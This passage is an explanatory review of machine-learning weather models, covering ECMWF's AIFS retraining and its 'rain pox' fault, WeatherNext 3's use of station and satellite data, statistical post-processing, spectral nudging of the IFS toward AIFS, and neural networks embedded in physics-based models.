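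Version 2 still did poorly in the Arctic, where its temperature errors were up to 30% larger than those of the old AIFS when each version was started from its own analysis and scored against it. The five months covered mid-May to September and December 2024, so the network had trained on only one month of winter sea ice in the new form. When scored against observations, the AIFS ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the new IFS did.

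A smaller change had contributed to forecast errors the year before. AIFS Single did well at first after it became operational in February 2025, but then it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF staff called "rain pox". According to ECMWF (2026), one cause was that a new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture values that AIFS starts from. AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain because its training put too much weight on soil moisture. ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model, which removed the false rain. It released the corrected version on 27 August 2025.

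ECMWF had added soil moisture as a new input, mainly to help forecast drought. Its absence may also explain some of the older models' errors in heatwaves. Adding an input that matters for extremes can therefore introduce new faults, and good average scores may not reveal them.

ECMWF has tried to reduce this dependence. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presents two versions of a model for forecasts several weeks ahead. ECMWF fine-tuned one on operational analyses for real-time use and trained the other only on ERA5, so a new IFS cycle does not affect the second version. Models from outside developers are harder to adapt. ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models* reports that ECMWF tested how IFS cycle 50r1 would affect four of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and stopped running them when the cycle went live.

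### Learning from raw observations

A model that learned directly from measurements would not need ERA5 or a new adjustment for each IFS cycle. WeatherNext 3 is a step toward such a model. It still starts from ECMWF's analysis and trains mostly on ERA5 and ECMWF data, but it also learns to forecast temperature and humidity at weather stations, satellite estimates of rain, and the tracks and strength of cyclones.

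At stations excluded from training, its temperature forecasts for the first days had a CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's. Part of this gain comes from correcting for local conditions, which weather services also do for physics-based forecasts after the model has run. Rasp and colleagues corrected the other forecasts only for height, so the 40% overstates the lead over a fully corrected physics-based forecast.

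WeatherNext 3's measured improvement in rain forecasts depends heavily on the data used to score them. At short lead times, its CRPS, a measure of forecast error, was up to 60% lower than that of earlier global ensembles when scored against a satellite product called IMERG, 30% lower against US radar and 10% lower against rain gauges. IMERG was also one of the model's training targets, so the 10% is probably the best guide to the improvement people on the ground would notice.

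Station data may help less with extremes. To remove faulty readings, the developers discarded training reports that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. This filter also removes correct readings from places where ERA5 was badly wrong, such as a valley that got far hotter than ERA5 shows. The developers also added 2,000 artificial stations for every hour, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's data, because the forecasts had strong biases in regions with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. ERA5 therefore still influences what the model learns from stations.

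Observations of this kind also cover fewer years. WeatherNext 3's satellite images begin in 2016 and its rain estimates in 1999, while its ERA5 data go back to 1959. Training on measurements can give a model more accurate examples, but the shorter records contain fewer rare events.

ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP uses observations alone. Shipway and colleagues warn that such models would be vulnerable to gaps in the data, changes in an instrument's calibration and upgrades to the observing network. If a new satellite measures slightly differently from the old one, developers might have to fine-tune the model again, much as they now do after a new IFS cycle.

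### Correcting forecasts after the model has run

Physics-based forecasts also have a part that is quick to retrain. Weather services have corrected model output statistically since at least the 1970s, a step called post-processing. The simplest version fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

corrected forecast = a + b × raw forecast

Suppose that in Lyon, days with a forecast of 30 °C reached 31 °C on average, and days with a forecast of 36 °C reached 38 °C. The line through these two points has slope b = 1.17 and intercept a = −4, so it corrects a forecast of 38 °C to 40.3 °C. A computer can refit these two constants in a fraction of a second. The corrected forecast can be higher than any temperature in the data, although the straight line may not hold there.

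Newer methods replace the line with decision trees or neural networks. Messori and colleagues list gains for many kinds of hazardous weather:

- For rain, a neural network reduced the RMSE of a high-resolution regional model by 13–16%, which added more than a day of useful lead time. It worked best for extreme events.
- For wind gusts in storms over the north-eastern United States, another network reduced the RMSE by 47%.
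- During the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, machine learning reduced HRES's errors over mountainous terrain by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed.
- For locally extreme rain in the United States, decision trees added significant skill to both the American and the ECMWF ensembles.

Most of these studies compare the corrected forecast with the raw one, which is easy to beat, especially in the mountains, where a coarse grid gets the ground's elevation wrong. They show that a raw physics-based forecast is a poor measure of what weather services can deliver. In the test on record heat in 2022, a simple correction of the IFS ensemble halved WeatherNext 2's lead.

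Correction can also improve learned forecasts. Guan and colleagues corrected forecasts made several weeks ahead by ECMWF's physics-based model and its learned model, AIFS. Their system ranked first for every variable and lead time in ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition, ahead of six forecast centres and AIFS itself.

Post-processing has to be updated whenever the model changes, because each new version makes different errors. ECMWF recalibrates ecPoint, its system for correcting rain forecasts, with every IFS cycle, according to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026). To get enough examples, forecast centres run the new version on past dates. AIFS-SUBS, for instance, repeats each forecast for the same calendar day in the 20 previous years. The correction is still based on past weather, and it can do little about a storm that the model did not forecast at all.

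### Steering a physics-based model with a learned forecast

Spectral nudging gently pulls the large-scale flow of a physics-based forecast towards that of a learned forecast. The aim is to combine the learned models' better large-scale flow with the physics-based models' sharper detail.

Husain and colleagues nudged GEM, the Canadian global model, toward GraphCast's forecasts, but only for patterns more than about 2,250 km across. This gained up to 34 hours of lead time. Su and colleagues combined China's CMA-GFS with FuXi. The combined model kept CMA-GFS's skill at forecasting the intensity of rain and cyclones, and gained FuXi's skill at forecasting the circulation, rain patterns and cyclone tracks.

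The test by Polichtchouk and colleagues gives the most detail on extremes. They first ran a ten-day forecast with a version of AIFS on a coarse grid of about 120 km. At each time step, the IFS then computed the weather as usual and added one more term for patterns wider than 2,000 km:

change in IFS = usual change − (IFS value − AIFS value) / 12 hours

If the IFS is 2 °C warmer than AIFS over a large region, this term cools it by about 0.17 °C in the first hour. With no other influences, the gap would shrink to 0.7 °C after 12 hours. The term applies only to temperature (adjusted for humidity) and the rotation of the wind, and only in the lower atmosphere, where most weather occurs. The IFS computes smaller features, such as fronts and thunderstorms, without being adjusted toward AIFS. The method increases the computing the IFS requires by about 13%.

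The steered IFS gained up to a day and a half of lead time in the tropics and 12–18 hours elsewhere. The number of very poor six-day forecasts fell from 32 to 17 across Europe, North America and East Asia. The table compares the steered IFS's errors with those of the normal IFS. For heat, cold, rain and wind, the researchers used weather stations in the northern hemisphere and a score that covers all days, so exaggerating forecasts doesn't improve the score.

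| Extreme | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| Heat of at least 35 °C and cold of −10 °C or below | Errors up to 9% lower, with the largest gains over flat land |
| At least 30 mm of rain in a day | Up to 5% lower over hills and mountains in summer; slightly higher in winter, but not significantly |
| Wind of at least 8 m/s | Slightly lower at longer lead times |
| Tropical cyclone track | Up to about 50 km lower |
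| Tropical cyclone intensity | Little change |

These gains are useful, but the thresholds are far from record levels. About 1% of winds at the stations reach 8 m/s, and −10 °C is an ordinary winter temperature in much of Canada and Russia. AIFS on its own was still better than the steered IFS at forecasting temperature near the ground, and was about a day ahead in the tropics.

Steering makes part of a physics-based system quick to retrain. The 10% gain from newer fine-tuning data came from this setup, and ECMWF could update the network without changing the physics. But if a new large-scale pattern is missing from the network's training data, the network could pull the IFS back towards patterns that are in that data. The pull is weak enough that it would only partly override the IFS's own forecast, but nobody has tested it on such a case.

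Steering can also hide faults in the physics. When Polichtchouk and colleagues doubled the rate at which storms mix in outside air, the normal IFS became less accurate at forecasting temperatures and winds higher in the atmosphere. With steering, it lost only about half as much accuracy. The researchers advise developers to keep testing changes to the physics without steering as well.

### Neural networks inside a physics-based model

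Developers can also replace individual parameterisations with neural networks. The simplest kind of replacement, called an emulator, learns to reproduce the results of an existing parameterisation in less time. Song and Roh replaced the radiation calculation in South Korea's operational model with a network that ran up to 2,000 times faster and did not significantly reduce accuracy for rain or temperature.

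The whole model speeds up far less than that. If radiation took 10% of the computing time, making it almost instant would save at most 10%. Halving the grid spacing takes eight times as much computing, so the time saved would allow a grid only about 3.5% finer. An emulator also copies the errors of the original rule, and developers have to retrain it when they change that rule.

NeuralGCM, a model from Google, goes deeper. Equations compute the large-scale flow, and a network supplies the effects of everything too small for the grid:

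change in the atmosphere = equations(state) + network(state)

The developers trained the two parts together, adjusting the network to reduce the error of the complete forecast. The network can therefore learn to make up for errors caused by the coarse grid, which a network that only copied an old rule could not do. The equations still hold in new weather, but the network depends on its training data as a fully learned model does. Messori and colleagues found few tests of embedded networks on extreme events, so how useful these networks are for forecasting extremes is mostly unknown.

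### Has faster retraining led to better forecasts of new extremes?

Faster retraining lets developers try to improve forecasts of new extremes, but there is no evidence so far that they have succeeded. The tests of training on newer years all measured average skill rather than skill on extremes. Post-processing and steering have improved forecasts of extremes, but those gains came from combining methods and were for weather with many precedents.

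A direct test would score several copies of one model, differing only in their last training year, on the records of a later year. This would take fairly little work because Google already has suitable copies. Rasp and colleagues trained versions of WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and up to June 2026. On records from late 2026, the older versions would do worse simply because they had never trained on the 50r1 analysis. Running the 2022, 2023 and 2024 versions on the records of 2025, and checking them against weather stations, would largely avoid that problem.
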